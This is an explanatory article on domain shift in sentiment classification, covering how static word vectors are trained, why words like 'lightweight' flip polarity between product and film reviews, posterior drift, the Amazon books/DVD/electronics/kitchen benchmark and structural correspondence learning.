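# How word meanings shift between review domains, and why word vectors from one domain mislead sentiment models on another

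## Word vectors, review classifiers and domains

Sentiment classification automatically determines whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion, known as its *polarity*. Studios use it to gauge how audiences received a film, and shops use it to sort product reviews. The field developed largely on reviews because their star ratings can serve as labels without separate annotation. One early benchmark, from 2002, held 2,000 film reviews, half of them positive. Its conventions shaped the field for decades, according to Gosai, De and colleagues (2026) in *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews*.

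A classifier trained on one kind of review often does worse on another. One reason is that some words change meaning, as when "lightweight" is praise for a camera but a complaint about a novel. Another is how programs represent words. Since about 2013 they have commonly used *word vectors*, also called embeddings, which are lists of numbers, one per word, that a training program derives from the words that occur nearby in a large body of text. These vectors capture a lot about which words a word appears with, but less about whether it is praise.

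### Domains

A *domain* is a body of text about one kind of thing. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Domain-Sensitive and Sentiment-Aware Word Embeddings*, treat each Amazon product category as a domain and print sample reviews from several. A book reviewer writes, "This is a great book for anyone learning how to handle dogs." Someone who grew up around drag racing says of a documentary that "this film gives a great view of what it was like". An electronics customer reports that "my CD-changer died after a couple of weeks". The first two reviews are positive, and both use the obvious opinion word "great". The last is negative and expresses its complaint through "died", but it contains no word that would be on a general list of insults.

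The *source domain* is the one whose labelled reviews train the classifier, and the *target domain* is the one where the classifier is then used. If a shop has thousands of rated book reviews and many unrated comments about toasters, books are its source and kitchen appliances are its target. Some authors use the terms more loosely, for the text that supplies the word vectors. In one experiment in *A Simple Regularization-based Algorithm for Learning Cross-Domain Word Embeddings* (Yang, Lu and Zheng, 2017), the source is Wikipedia and the target is a collection of biomedical abstracts. The vectors there come from text without opinion labels.

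### How skip-gram learns a vector

Most methods for learning word vectors start from the *distributional hypothesis*, the assumption that words with related meanings appear in similar contexts. Skip-gram, which researchers at Google introduced in 2013, applies this assumption by moving through a text one word at a time and trying to predict the words on either side. For example, with a window of two words each way, when it reaches "great" in the sentence "this mixer is great but loud", it should predict "mixer", "is", "but" and "loud".

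Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, state the goal as making this quantity as large as possible:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{-c\le j\le c,\ j\neq 0}\log p(w_{t+j}\mid w_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of words in the training text, $w_t$ is the word at position $t$, $c$ is the size of the window, and $p(w_{t+j}\mid w_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to a neighbouring word, given the current one. Calculating that probability exactly means comparing the current word with every word in the vocabulary, which can run from a hundred thousand to ten million entries, at every step. So the paper swaps each $\log p$ for something cheaper, which it calls *negative sampling*:

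$$\log\sigma\!\left(v_{w_I}\cdot v'_{w_O}\right)+k\;\mathbb{E}_{w_N\sim P_n}\!\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\,v_{w_I}\cdot v'_{w_N}\right)\right]$$

The symbols need unpacking:

- $w_I$ is the current word and $w_O$ is a word that really did occur near it.
- Every word has two vectors, $v$ for its appearances as the current word and $v'$ for its appearances as a neighbour. People usually keep only $v$ once training ends.
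- The dot between two vectors means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.
- $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A dot product of 2 becomes about 0.88, and one of −2 becomes about 0.12.
- $k$ is how many "noise" words the program draws at random for comparison, and $w_N$ is one of them. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 useful for small training sets; for large ones 2 to 5 can be enough.
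- $P_n$ is the distribution that the noise words come from: each word's frequency raised to the power 3/4, then rescaled so that the total is 1. A word 16 times as common as another therefore comes up only 8 times as often.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws.

So the first term raises the dot product between a word and its true neighbours, and the second lowers the dot product between the word and random others. Repeated over billions of words, these adjustments move words with similar neighbours towards the same region.

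GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning of Stanford published in 2014, produces similar vectors but starts by counting. It tabulates how often each pair of words occurs together in the whole text and then, according to the Stanford NLP Group's project page, fits vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of the co-occurrence probabilities. Both methods produce *static* vectors, meaning that a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. People rarely train these from scratch. Instead, they download *general-purpose vectors*, trained once on news, Wikipedia or the web, and reuse them for other tasks, including those involving reviews.

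To compare two vectors $a$ and $b$, the usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the dot product divided by both lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A word's *nearest neighbours* are the words whose vectors are most similar to its own by this measure. For "frog", the GloVe page lists "frogs" and "toad", followed by *litoria* and *leptodactylidae*, a genus and a family of frogs that few people could name.

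### From a review to a prediction

A review is a string of words, and a classifier needs a single list of numbers. The simplest remedy is to average. Shi and colleagues take the vectors of all the words in a review, average them, and pass the result to a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the flat boundary leaving the widest gap between positive and negative training examples. What it learns is a list of weights $\theta$, as long as a word vector, and a constant $b$. For a review of $n$ words,

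$$\text{score}=\theta\cdot\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_{w_i}\right)+b$$

A score above zero means "positive" and one below zero means "negative".

The score can be rewritten as the average of $\theta\cdot v_w$ over the words in the review, plus $b$. Each word therefore has a fixed value, and word order has no effect, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" get the same score. A word also has the same value in a book review as in a blender review, because neither $\theta$ nor $v_w$ depends on the domain.

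Word vectors also let a classifier score words that are missing from its labelled reviews. Suppose "overpriced" appeared in those reviews but "pricey" did not. A classifier that only counts words has no weight for "pricey". One that uses vectors can still score it, and the score will be similar to that of "overpriced" if the two vectors are close. This is the main reason to use vectors in sentiment classification, but it also causes errors, because an unseen word gets a score similar to its neighbours' even when its sentiment differs from theirs.

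### Why "good" and "bad" are neighbours

Words with similar vectors often differ in meaning. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Two of these, "cheaper" and "inexpensive", have the opposite sense. The nearest neighbour of "east" is "west".

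"Good" and "bad" get similar vectors because of the training objective. Yang and colleagues write the skip-gram objective as a sum over pairs of a word and a neighbour, with each pair weighted by the number of times it occurs. If the neighbours' vectors are held fixed, the text affects the vector for "good" only through those counts. If "bad" occurred beside "battery", "very", "plot" and every other word in the same proportions as "good" does, the same vector would be best for both. The real proportions differ somewhat, so the vectors do too. But people say "the battery is good" and "the battery is bad" in the same places, and nothing in the objective marks one as praise.

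Words with opposite sentiment can have similar vectors and still be separated by a classifier, as an invented example with two-number vectors shows. Let "good" be (3, 1) and "bad" be (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, yet a classifier with weights (0, 1) separates them perfectly, scoring them +1 and −1. Now put each word in a ten-word review whose other nine words are all (1, 0). The averaged vectors are (1.2, 0.1) and (1.2, −0.1), with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The scores still have the right signs, but they are a tenth as large. If enough of the other words have small negative second numbers, the classifier will score the "good" review as negative. The difference in sentiment is still present in the vectors, but it is a small part of the signal, and other words can outweigh it.

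In *Refining Word Embeddings for Sentiment Analysis*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2017) found the ten nearest neighbours of each word in a list of 13,915 English words that people had rated from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive). The neighbours of "good", rated 7.89, included "bad" at 3.24 and "lousy" at 3.14. On average, about 24% of a word's neighbours had the opposite polarity, with both skip-gram and GloVe vectors. That is a high rate for anyone relying on neighbours to judge sentiment, but random draws from an evenly balanced list would have the opposite polarity about half the time, so the vectors do carry some information about polarity.

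The same authors then moved each listed word closer to neighbours with similar ratings, which cut the share of wrong neighbours to about 14%. On film-review sentences, the accuracy of a network that averages word vectors before classifying rose from 84.5% to 87.0% with skip-gram vectors, and from 85.7% to 87.3% with GloVe. So confusing opposites lowers accuracy by about two points here. The test covers only one domain, where the classifier has thousands of labelled film sentences from which to learn the direction that separates praise from blame.

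Shi and colleagues set a harder task, in which a classifier had to predict the polarity of single words from their vectors alone. They used a list of 3,978 opinion words and a score from 0 to 1 that averages performance on the positive and negative words. Skip-gram vectors trained only on book reviews scored about 0.74, those trained on electronics reviews about 0.63, and those trained on kitchen reviews about 0.46. The kitchen score is only slightly better than the 0.40 or so that a classifier would get by always answering "negative", since the list has roughly twice as many negative words as positive. Some of the gap between domains probably comes from opinion words that seldom or never occur in kitchen reviews, which leaves little text from which to learn their vectors. A cleaner comparison trains both methods on the same text. On combined reviews from two domains, a method that also learns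 from the star ratings beat plain skip-gram in all six pairings, by between 0.035 and 0.114, because the ratings supplied information about polarity that neighbouring words alone did not.

### What has replaced static vectors, and where they survive

A *contextual* vector belongs to one occurrence of a word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with the word "bank". A static method gives the word the same vector whether the sentence is about withdrawing money or sitting by a river, while a contextual model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, uses the whole sentence to compute a different vector for each. According to *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025), Ethayarajh found in 2019 that static vectors can account for less than 5% of the variation in BERT's contextual ones.

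Contextual models have largely replaced static word vectors. Nguyen, Sai and Nguyen (2026), in *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing*, classified 149 papers on embedding methods and found that the odds of a paper being about contextual or whole-sentence methods rose 6.4-fold after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. For film reviews, Gosai and colleagues put accuracy at about 82% for early classifiers that counted words, 86–91% with static vectors, 94–97% with BERT and its relatives, and 97–98% with large language models. Those figures come from standard benchmarks whose training and test reviews are of the same kind, so they are a poor guide to accuracy in a different domain.

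Static vectors are still used where speed, memory or simplicity matters. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained GloVe on newer text, partly because the 2014 vectors had no entry for "covid". They recommend static vectors for efficient models, settings with few resources and interpretability work. Static vectors are also a useful baseline for larger models. In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), they were enough to classify twelve emotions in stories written to avoid naming them, so word associations carry quite a lot of emotional information, even if they don't clearly separate positive from negative.

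The clearest speed comparison comes from *StaRSE* (Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Russian sentence encoder that averages fixed word-piece vectors, much as Shi and colleagues average word vectors. The encoder takes 0.08 milliseconds per sentence on an ordinary processor, against 1.43 for the contextual model closest to it in quality, and scores 2.6 points lower than that model on a 100-point benchmark. Larger contextual models score considerably higher than both. Malashenko and colleagues acknowledge that averaging loses word order and the sense that a word takes from its context.

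## One word in two kinds of review: "lightweight"

A classifier that averages fixed word vectors relies on each word having much the same sentiment wherever it appears, but the sentiment of "lightweight" changes with the domain. In reviews of portable electronics it is usually praise, because a light device is easier to carry. In film reviews it is usually a complaint that the film gave its audience little to think about. *Unsupervised Cross-Domain Word Representation Learning* (Bollegala, Maehara and Kawarabayashi, 2015) uses this contrast to argue that a word needs a separate vector for each domain.

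Amazon customers use "lightweight" as both praise and criticism. In reviews printed by Shi and colleagues, an electronics buyer writes "I love the fact that it's small and lightweight", and a vacuum cleaner owner calls the machine "lightweight and easy to use". A reader finds Seth Godin's books "incredibly lightweight" and lacking in substance. One DVD reviewer defends a cast with "These are not 'lightweight' actors", which is a compliment only because the word is an insult in that context. A classifier trained on electronics reviews would count "lightweight" in that sentence as praise, and might correctly label the sentence positive by accident.

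### A worked example

Suppose that each word vector has only two numbers. The first runs from complaint (negative) to praise (positive), and the second from hardware (negative) to stories (positive). One set of vectors comes from electronics reviews and another from film reviews, and both share these axes. In practice, separate training runs generally produce unrelated axes. All the numbers in this example are invented.

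| Word | Vector from electronics reviews | Vector from film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| lightweight | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.7, 0.5) |
| forgettable | none | (−0.9, 0.4) |
| plot | (−0.1, 0.1) | (0.0, 0.9) |

A classifier learns from labelled electronics reviews. Nearly all of them are about hardware, so the second number doesn't help predict the rating. The classifier ends up with weights (1, 0) and a constant of zero, which means it averages only the first numbers.

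Now the classifier has to classify the film review "lightweight, forgettable plot". With the electronics vectors, the three words contribute 0.8, 0 and −0.1. "Forgettable" contributes 0 because it never occurred in the electronics text. The average is +0.23, so the classifier predicts a positive review. With the film vectors, the contributions are −0.7, −0.9 and 0. The average is −0.53, so the same classifier correctly predicts a negative review.

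Swapping in the film vector for one word at a time shows how much each error matters. Correcting only "lightweight" lowers the average to −0.27. Correcting only "forgettable" lowers it to −0.07, barely enough to make it correctly negative. Correcting only "plot" makes the average slightly worse, raising it to +0.27.

"Forgettable" has no vector, so it contributes nothing and the classifier loses a piece of evidence. "Lightweight" has the wrong vector, so it contributes 0.8 when it should contribute −0.7. That difference of 1.5 is enough to decide a three-word review. In a 100-word review, it would move the average by only 0.015 and would change the prediction only if the other words nearly cancelled out.

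### Flipped, shifted and missing words

A *polarity flip* occurs when a word is positive in one domain and negative in another. In *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002), Turney gives the example of "unpredictable", which is negative about a car's steering but may be positive about a film's plot, although it means the same thing in both. He used the example to explain why his program scored pairs of words instead of single adjectives. The program rated each pair by how much more strongly it was associated with "excellent" than with "poor" on the web, then averaged the ratings over a review. Turney didn't measure how often "unpredictable" flips, and he acknowledged that he had not shown two-word phrases to be necessary. A neighbouring word also doesn't always help. "Unpredictable steering" is clearly about a vehicle, but "very lightweight" doesn't show what is being reviewed.

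Other flips are easy to find. Islam, Dong and de Melo (2020), in *Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons Induced from Labeled Documents*, point out that "hot" tends to be positive for music and negative for a laptop, and that "twist", which is not praise in general, often is in a film review. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon*, add "crush" for blenders and "cold" for fridges, both of them good things there. Shi and colleagues give "mysterious", which helps to sell a novel but is a bad sign in electronics, where one customer's caller ID "mysteriously stopped working". (They reduce words to their stems before training, so the adjective and the adverb count as one word.)

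In a *sense shift*, the word refers to different things. "Apple" is a technology company in electronics reviews and a fruit in food reviews. Neither use is necessarily positive or negative, but a vector learned from food reviews would place the word near other fruit, and a classifier would then score the company as if it were a fruit. "Die" is more damaging because an owner who says a CD changer died is complaining, while a reviewer who says a person dies in a book may just be describing the plot. Turney found a similar problem with films. His program classified 84% of car reviews correctly but only 66% of film reviews, and he suspected that descriptions of unpleasant scenes lowered the scores of good films. One five-star review of *The Matrix* lost points for describing a character as "even more evil", which the reviewer had loved. Adding a constant to every film review's score did not raise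 accuracy, and Turney took this to mean that negative reviews often mention pleasant scenes too.

"Lightweight" changes in both sense and polarity, since it refers to physical weight in one domain and to intellectual depth in the other. The distinction still matters because the two kinds of change need different fixes. Giving each sense of a word its own vector would help with "apple" but not with "unpredictable", which has only one sense.

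The *missing-word problem* is simpler. Some opinion words in the target domain never appear in the source domain, so the classifier has learned nothing about them. Bollegala, Weir and Carroll (2011), in *Using Multiple Sources to Construct a Sentiment Sensitive Thesaurus for Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, list "durable" and "light" as praise for electronics, and "exciting" and "thriller" as praise for books, where "boring" and "lengthy" are complaints. A model trained only on book reviews may have no weight for "delicious" or "rust". It would then struggle with a review saying that a new grill makes delicious burgers or that new knives are already rusting. It would do better on "high quality" and "disappointed", which people use about both books and kitchen goods.

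Their remedy was to build a thesaurus automatically from the words that occur together in reviews and from the ratings of labelled reviews. If the thesaurus links "delicious" to "excellent", the program can add "excellent" to a review that contains only "delicious", which gives the classifier a word it can use. Word vectors can fill such gaps too. But the thesaurus has one entry per word and a static method has one vector per word, so neither can record that "lightweight" is good in one domain and bad in another.

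### Why training on everything does not cure it

Training the vectors on text from every domain at once would not fix "lightweight", because the word's single vector would combine its neighbours from all the domains. It would only help with missing words, since "forgettable" and "rust" will both occur somewhere.

Let $p(c\mid w)$ be the probability that a neighbour of the word $w$, picked at random from the pooled text, is the word $c$. For any collection of domains $d$,

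$$p(c\mid w)=\sum_{d}p(d\mid w)\,p(c\mid w,d)$$

Here $p(d\mid w)$ is the share of the word's uses that fall in domain $d$, and $p(c\mid w,d)$ is the probability of the neighbour $c$ within that domain. Pooling the text therefore averages the domains' probabilities, weighting each domain by its share of the word's uses.

Suppose that 90% of the uses of "lightweight" are in electronics reviews and 10% are in film reviews. Suppose also that "pocket" makes up 8% of its neighbours in electronics reviews and "plot" makes up 6% in film reviews. If neither word occurs beside "lightweight" in the other domain, their shares in the pooled text are 0.9 × 8% = 7.2% for "pocket" and 0.1 × 6% = 0.6% for "plot". "Pocket" is then twelve times as common a neighbour as "plot", although the two are about equally typical within their own domains.

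A result from Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), shows what this does to the vector. They asked what dot product skip-gram is aiming for when it adjusts the vectors of a word $w$ and a neighbour $c$. Write $\#(w,c)$ for the number of times the pair occurs, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ for the number of pairs that contain each word, $|D|$ for the number of pairs in all, and $x$ for the dot product $v_w\cdot v'_c$. If the program draws noise words in proportion to their plain frequency, the part of the objective that depends on this pair is

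$$\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x)$$

The first part pushes $x$ up and the second pushes it down. They balance where the slope is zero, and since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^{x}$, that happens at

$$x=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k=\log\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c)}-\log k$$

The logarithm of $p(c\mid w)/p(c)$ is the *pointwise mutual information* of the two words, which Turney used to measure association with "excellent" and "poor". It is positive when the words occur together more often than they would by chance. Every count in the formula covers the whole training text, and the formula has no term for the domain.

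Suppose "pocket" and "plot" each make up 0.002 of all neighbours in the pooled text, and $k$ is 5. The target for "lightweight" with "pocket" is then log(36) − log(5), or 1.97. With "plot" it is log(3) − log(5), or −0.51. If the uses of "lightweight" had been split evenly between the domains, the targets would have been 1.39 for "pocket" and 1.10 for "plot". So the imbalance alone moves "lightweight" away from the vocabulary of films. Some of the film usage remains, because the target depends on the logarithm of the probability, and a tenfold drop in probability lowers it by only 2.3.

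Real vectors only approximate the targets given by the formula. Levy and Goldberg assumed vectors long enough to match every target, although *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) derives the same targets without that assumption. When Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on Wikipedia with $k$ at 5, vectors of 500 numbers missed the best possible value of the objective by 36%, and vectors of 1,000 numbers by 7%. When vectors can't match every target, the objective penalises errors on frequent pairs more heavily than errors on rare ones. This further disadvantages the film usage, whose pairs are rare in the pooled text.

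Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, reach a similar conclusion about the vector itself. They imagine going through a text by hand and replacing an ambiguous word with a different invented word for each of its senses, so that every sense gets its own vector. Under their mathematical model of how text arises, the vector of the original word is approximately

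$$v_w\approx\frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{s_1}+\frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{s_2}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of times the two senses occur and $v_{s_1}$ and $v_{s_2}$ are their vectors.

They tested the formula by picking pairs of unrelated words, replacing both words in each pair with a single made-up word throughout Wikipedia, and training a vector for it. With GloVe, the average cosine similarity between the trained and predicted vectors was 0.91, both for 10 merged pairs and for 1,000. For 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77. The match is good but not exact, and random word pairs in an encyclopedia differ from one adjective used in two kinds of review.

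With the invented vectors, the formula gives "lightweight" a first number of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.7) = 0.65. "Forgettable" occurs only in film reviews, so it keeps its −0.9, and "plot" stays near 0. The classifier now scores "lightweight, forgettable plot" at −0.08, which is correct by a small margin, and only because pooling supplied "forgettable". It scores "lightweight plot" at about +0.33, which is wrong.

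Collecting more film reviews would not solve this either. With an even split, the first number for "lightweight" would be 0.05, which makes the word nearly useless in both domains. Once films account for more than about 53% of uses, the number turns negative and the classifier starts to misjudge cameras. No mixture gives both 0.8 for cameras and −0.7 for films. People who download general-purpose vectors can't choose the mixture, which depends on how often the news or the web uses the word in each sense.

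The average retains some information about the separate senses. Arora and colleagues recovered many of them by writing each word vector as a combination of at most five out of about 2,000 shared directions, each corresponding to a topic. For "tie", the method found clothing, sports results and electrical wiring, along with a less convincing direction for opera singers. But a classifier that multiplies the whole vector by a fixed set of weights does not use this structure. Even with the senses separated, a model would still have to identify which sense applies in a given review.

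Pooling reviews from two domains still usually helps. When Shi and colleagues trained skip-gram on two domains together, accuracy was 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points higher than with vectors from the better single domain, across all six pairings. The extra text improves the vectors for words that behave the same way in both domains, and these are probably the large majority. Wang and colleagues assume in their method that words that change polarity are much rarer than words that keep it. Pooling can therefore raise average accuracy even when the vector for "lightweight" is still misleading.

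### When the same text deserves two labels

Two things can change between a source and a target domain. If $x$ is the text of a review and $y$ is its label, the probability of meeting that review with that label is

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The first factor, $p(x)$, is how common a text is, and the second, $p(y\mid x)$, is how likely that text is to have a given label. Kitchen reviews mention rust far more often than book reviews do, which is a change in $p(x)$. A camera review and a book review that both consist of the words "very lightweight" should probably have different labels, which is a change in $p(y\mid x)$. Statisticians call a change in $p(y\mid x)$ *posterior drift*.

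A classifier that has the right value for every word can handle a change in which words occur. If it already treats "rust" as a complaint, it will still be right about "rust" when the word appears fifty times as often. In practice, classifiers don't have the right value for every word, so such changes do cause errors, but more labelled text can reduce them. Posterior drift is different because a word has no single right value to learn.

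An invented example shows how many errors can come from ignoring the domain. Suppose that 100 reviews consist only of the words "very lightweight", 90 of them about cameras and 10 about novels. 81 of the camera reviews are positive, but only one of the novel reviews is. A classifier given only the text must give all 100 the same answer. Its best choice is "positive", which is wrong for 18 reviews, including 9 of the 10 about novels. A classifier that is also given the domain can answer "positive" for cameras and "negative" for novels, and is wrong for 10. If the 100 reviews were split evenly between cameras and novels, with the same proportions of praise, the first classifier would be wrong for 50 and the second still for only 10.

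Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, prove a general version of this. They compare the best possible classifier that has only the text with the best possible one that also has some information about the domain. Under posterior drift, the error rate of the first exceeds that of the second by at least

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}$$

The quantity $\gamma$ measures how clear-cut the labels are given the domain information. It is the smallest gap, over all texts, between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely labels. The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how often the domain matters. It is the probability that two pieces of domain information, drawn independently for the same text, lead to different best labels.

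If all reviews were like the 100 above, $\gamma$ would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With 90 cameras and 10 novels, $\epsilon$ would be 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the guaranteed gap would be 7.2 percentage points, compared with an actual gap of 8. With an even split, the guaranteed gap would be 20 points and the actual gap 40. More training data cannot close the gap, because both classifiers are already the best possible of their kind.

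Zhu and colleagues use "domain" more broadly than most work on reviews. In their language experiments, each domain is a person who labels sentences or writes reviews, not a kind of product. For example, five annotators labeled the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life". Two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. The theorem applies equally well to product categories, but those experiments do not measure posterior drift between, say, books and cameras.

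If $x$ is the whole review, the domains may not conflict much. Zhu and colleagues show that a single classifier can be the best one for every domain if no text occurs in more than one of them, and most reviews nearly meet that condition. If a reviewer writes that something is lightweight and fits in a camera case, the review is not about a novel, and a sufficiently flexible classifier could infer this from the other words. Only short or vague reviews, such as "very lightweight", leave the domain unclear.

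But in the averaging classifier, "plot" cannot change what "lightweight" contributes. As two-word reviews, "lightweight camera" and "unpredictable plot" are praise, while "lightweight plot" and "unpredictable camera" are complaints. To get both "lightweight" reviews right, the classifier must give "camera" a higher value than "plot". To get both "unpredictable" reviews right, it must give "plot" a higher value than "camera". It cannot do both, whatever vectors it uses and however many labelled reviews it has, even though each review's domain is clear. Adding a domain term to the sum would not help, because it would shift both camera reviews equally and both plot reviews equally. The value of "lightweight" has to depend on the domain or on the words around it.

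## The Amazon review tests: books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances

To measure how much accuracy a classifier loses between domains, many researchers have used a collection of Amazon reviews that Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) put together for *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*. It covers books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Each of these four domains has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, plus several thousand more that serve as unlabelled text. Any domain can be the source and any of the other three the target, which makes twelve source-target pairs.

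Papers use slightly different versions of the collection. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) used 27,677 reviews, ranging from 5,586 for DVDs to 7,945 for kitchen appliances, and counted any rating of three stars or fewer as negative. *Graph Adaptive Semantic Transfer for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification* (2022) used 2,000 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled reviews per domain. Accuracies from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable, even when the papers cite the same data.

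### Transfer loss

Suppose a classifier trained on book reviews gets 75% of kitchen reviews right. That figure alone doesn't show whether the change of domain did any harm, because kitchen reviews might be hard for any classifier. Researchers therefore compare two classifiers on the same target reviews. The *unadapted baseline* learns from labelled source reviews and then classifies target reviews with no adjustment. The *in-domain ceiling* learns from labelled target reviews. *Transfer loss* is the difference between their errors:

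$$\text{transfer loss}=\varepsilon_T(h_S)-\varepsilon_T(h_T)$$

Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the share of target reviews that a classifier $h$ gets wrong, $h_S$ is the classifier trained on the source, and $h_T$ is the one trained on the target. "Ceiling" is a loose name, since a classifier trained on a lot of source text can sometimes beat one trained on few target reviews, which makes the transfer loss negative.

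The need for a ceiling is clear from the accuracies in *Unsupervised Sentiment Analysis by Transferring Multi-source Knowledge* (2021), which tested a neural method on all twelve combinations:

| Target domain | From kitchen | From electronics | From DVDs | From books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | – | 87.33% | 85.63% | 86.01% |
| Electronics | 85.06% | – | 84.05% | 84.32% |
| DVDs | 79.98% | 80.70% | – | 81.23% |
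| Books | 78.30% | 78.68% | 78.32% | – |

The published table labels its rows as source domains, but its caption fits only if they are targets. Within a row, the choice of source changes accuracy by at most 1.7 points, while average accuracy is almost 8 points higher for kitchen reviews than for book reviews. Book reviews may simply be harder to classify, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that classifiers transfer badly to books. Only a classifier trained on books could settle that. The method also seems to learn from all three other domains at once and to vary only which of them supplies its domain-specific features. That would make the differences within a row smaller than they would be for twelve separate classifiers.

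Simpler classifiers lose more accuracy between domains. In *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation*, logistic regression, a standard linear classifier that gives each word a weight, had an error rate up to 10 percentage points higher when trained on the source domain than when trained on the target domain. The loss also depends on the pair of domains, and Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira found that classifiers transferred well between electronics and kitchen appliances but less well between books and electronics. This is expected from the vocabulary, since a toaster and a radio can both break, arrive late or be easy to use, and most of those descriptions don't fit a novel.

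Their own method, an extension of an algorithm called structural correspondence learning, cut transfer loss by 46% on average compared with the unadapted baseline, and by 30% compared with the original algorithm. These percentages apply to the transfer loss, not to total error. Suppose that for one pair of domains the ceiling is 85% accuracy and the baseline is 75%. The transfer loss is 10 points, and a 46% cut reduces it to 5.4, so accuracy rises to 79.6%. Total error falls from 25% to 20.4%, a cut of only 18%. In this example, the original algorithm would have left a loss of about 7.7 points, since 5.4 is 30% less than that.

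### Structural correspondence learning, step by step

Structural correspondence learning mainly helps with words that are missing from the training domain. *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces* (Blitzer, Foster and Kakade, 2011) gives the example of "a breeze", which is praise in kitchen reviews but which a classifier trained on book reviews may not have learned. Unlabelled kitchen reviews can help, because people who write "a breeze" also tend to write "excellent" and "highly recommend", which the classifier has already learned from book reviews.

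*Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning* (Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira, 2006) introduced the algorithm for labelling words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, before it was applied to reviews.

The program first chooses *pivots*, words or phrases assumed to behave alike in both domains, and "excellent" is a good candidate.

It then trains one small classifier per pivot, whose only job is to guess from the other words in a review whether the pivot occurs there. This needs no ratings, since the program can check for itself whether a review contains "excellent". It can therefore use all the unlabelled reviews from both domains. If $x_j$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words occur in review $j$, and $p_\ell(x_j)$ records whether pivot number $\ell$ occurs, the program looks for the weights

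$$\hat w_\ell=\arg\min_w\ \sum_j L\big(w\cdot x_j,\;p_\ell(x_j)\big)+\mu\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$L$ is a penalty for wrong guesses, and the last term keeps the weights small. The program hides the pivot when guessing, since otherwise the task would be trivial. A word that often appears with "excellent" gets a positive weight, and a word that rarely does gets a negative one.

The program now has a table $W$ with one row per word and one column for each of the hundreds or thousands of pivots. Many columns are nearly the same, because pivots such as "excellent" and "wonderful" tend to appear with similar words. The program compresses the table with a *singular value decomposition*, which rewrites $W$ as a product $UDV^\top$. The columns of $U$ are directions, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. The program keeps the top $h$ directions as the rows of a smaller table $\theta$.

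Finally, it computes the $h$ numbers $\theta x$ for each review, adds them to the review's original list of words, and trains an ordinary sentiment classifier on the labelled source reviews. When the classifier is applied to target reviews, it uses both the words and the $h$ numbers again.

A tiny invented table makes the compression concrete. The source is books, the target is kitchen appliances, and there are two pivots.

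| Word | Weight for "excellent" | Weight for "disappointed" |
|---|---|---|
| gripping (books only) | 1 | −1 |
| predictable (books only) | −1 | 1 |
| durable (kitchen only) | 1 | −1 |
| rust (kitchen only) | −1 | 1 |

The decomposition finds one direction that accounts for the whole table. "Gripping" and "durable" both have a value of 0.5 on this direction, and "predictable" and "rust" both have −0.5. A classifier trained on book reviews with this direction as a new feature gives it a positive weight, because "gripping" and similar words appear in reviews with good ratings. The classifier has no weight for "durable", which was not in its training reviews, but the word's value of 0.5 on the new feature still raises the score.

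The 2006 experiment took a program trained on *Wall Street Journal* text and applied it to abstracts of biomedical papers. In "with normal signal transduction", the program wrongly labelled "signal" as an adjective. The pivots in this experiment were neighbouring words such as "required", "from" and "for", which follow "signal" in the abstracts and nouns such as "investment", "buyouts" and "jail" in the newspaper. With about 40,000 labelled newspaper sentences, structural correspondence learning raised accuracy on the abstracts from 87.9% to 88.9%. The gain was larger on words that the training text didn't contain, from 68.4% to 72.0%, which is consistent with the algorithm's purpose. The experiment used 25 directions, and anything from 20 to 100 gave much the same result.

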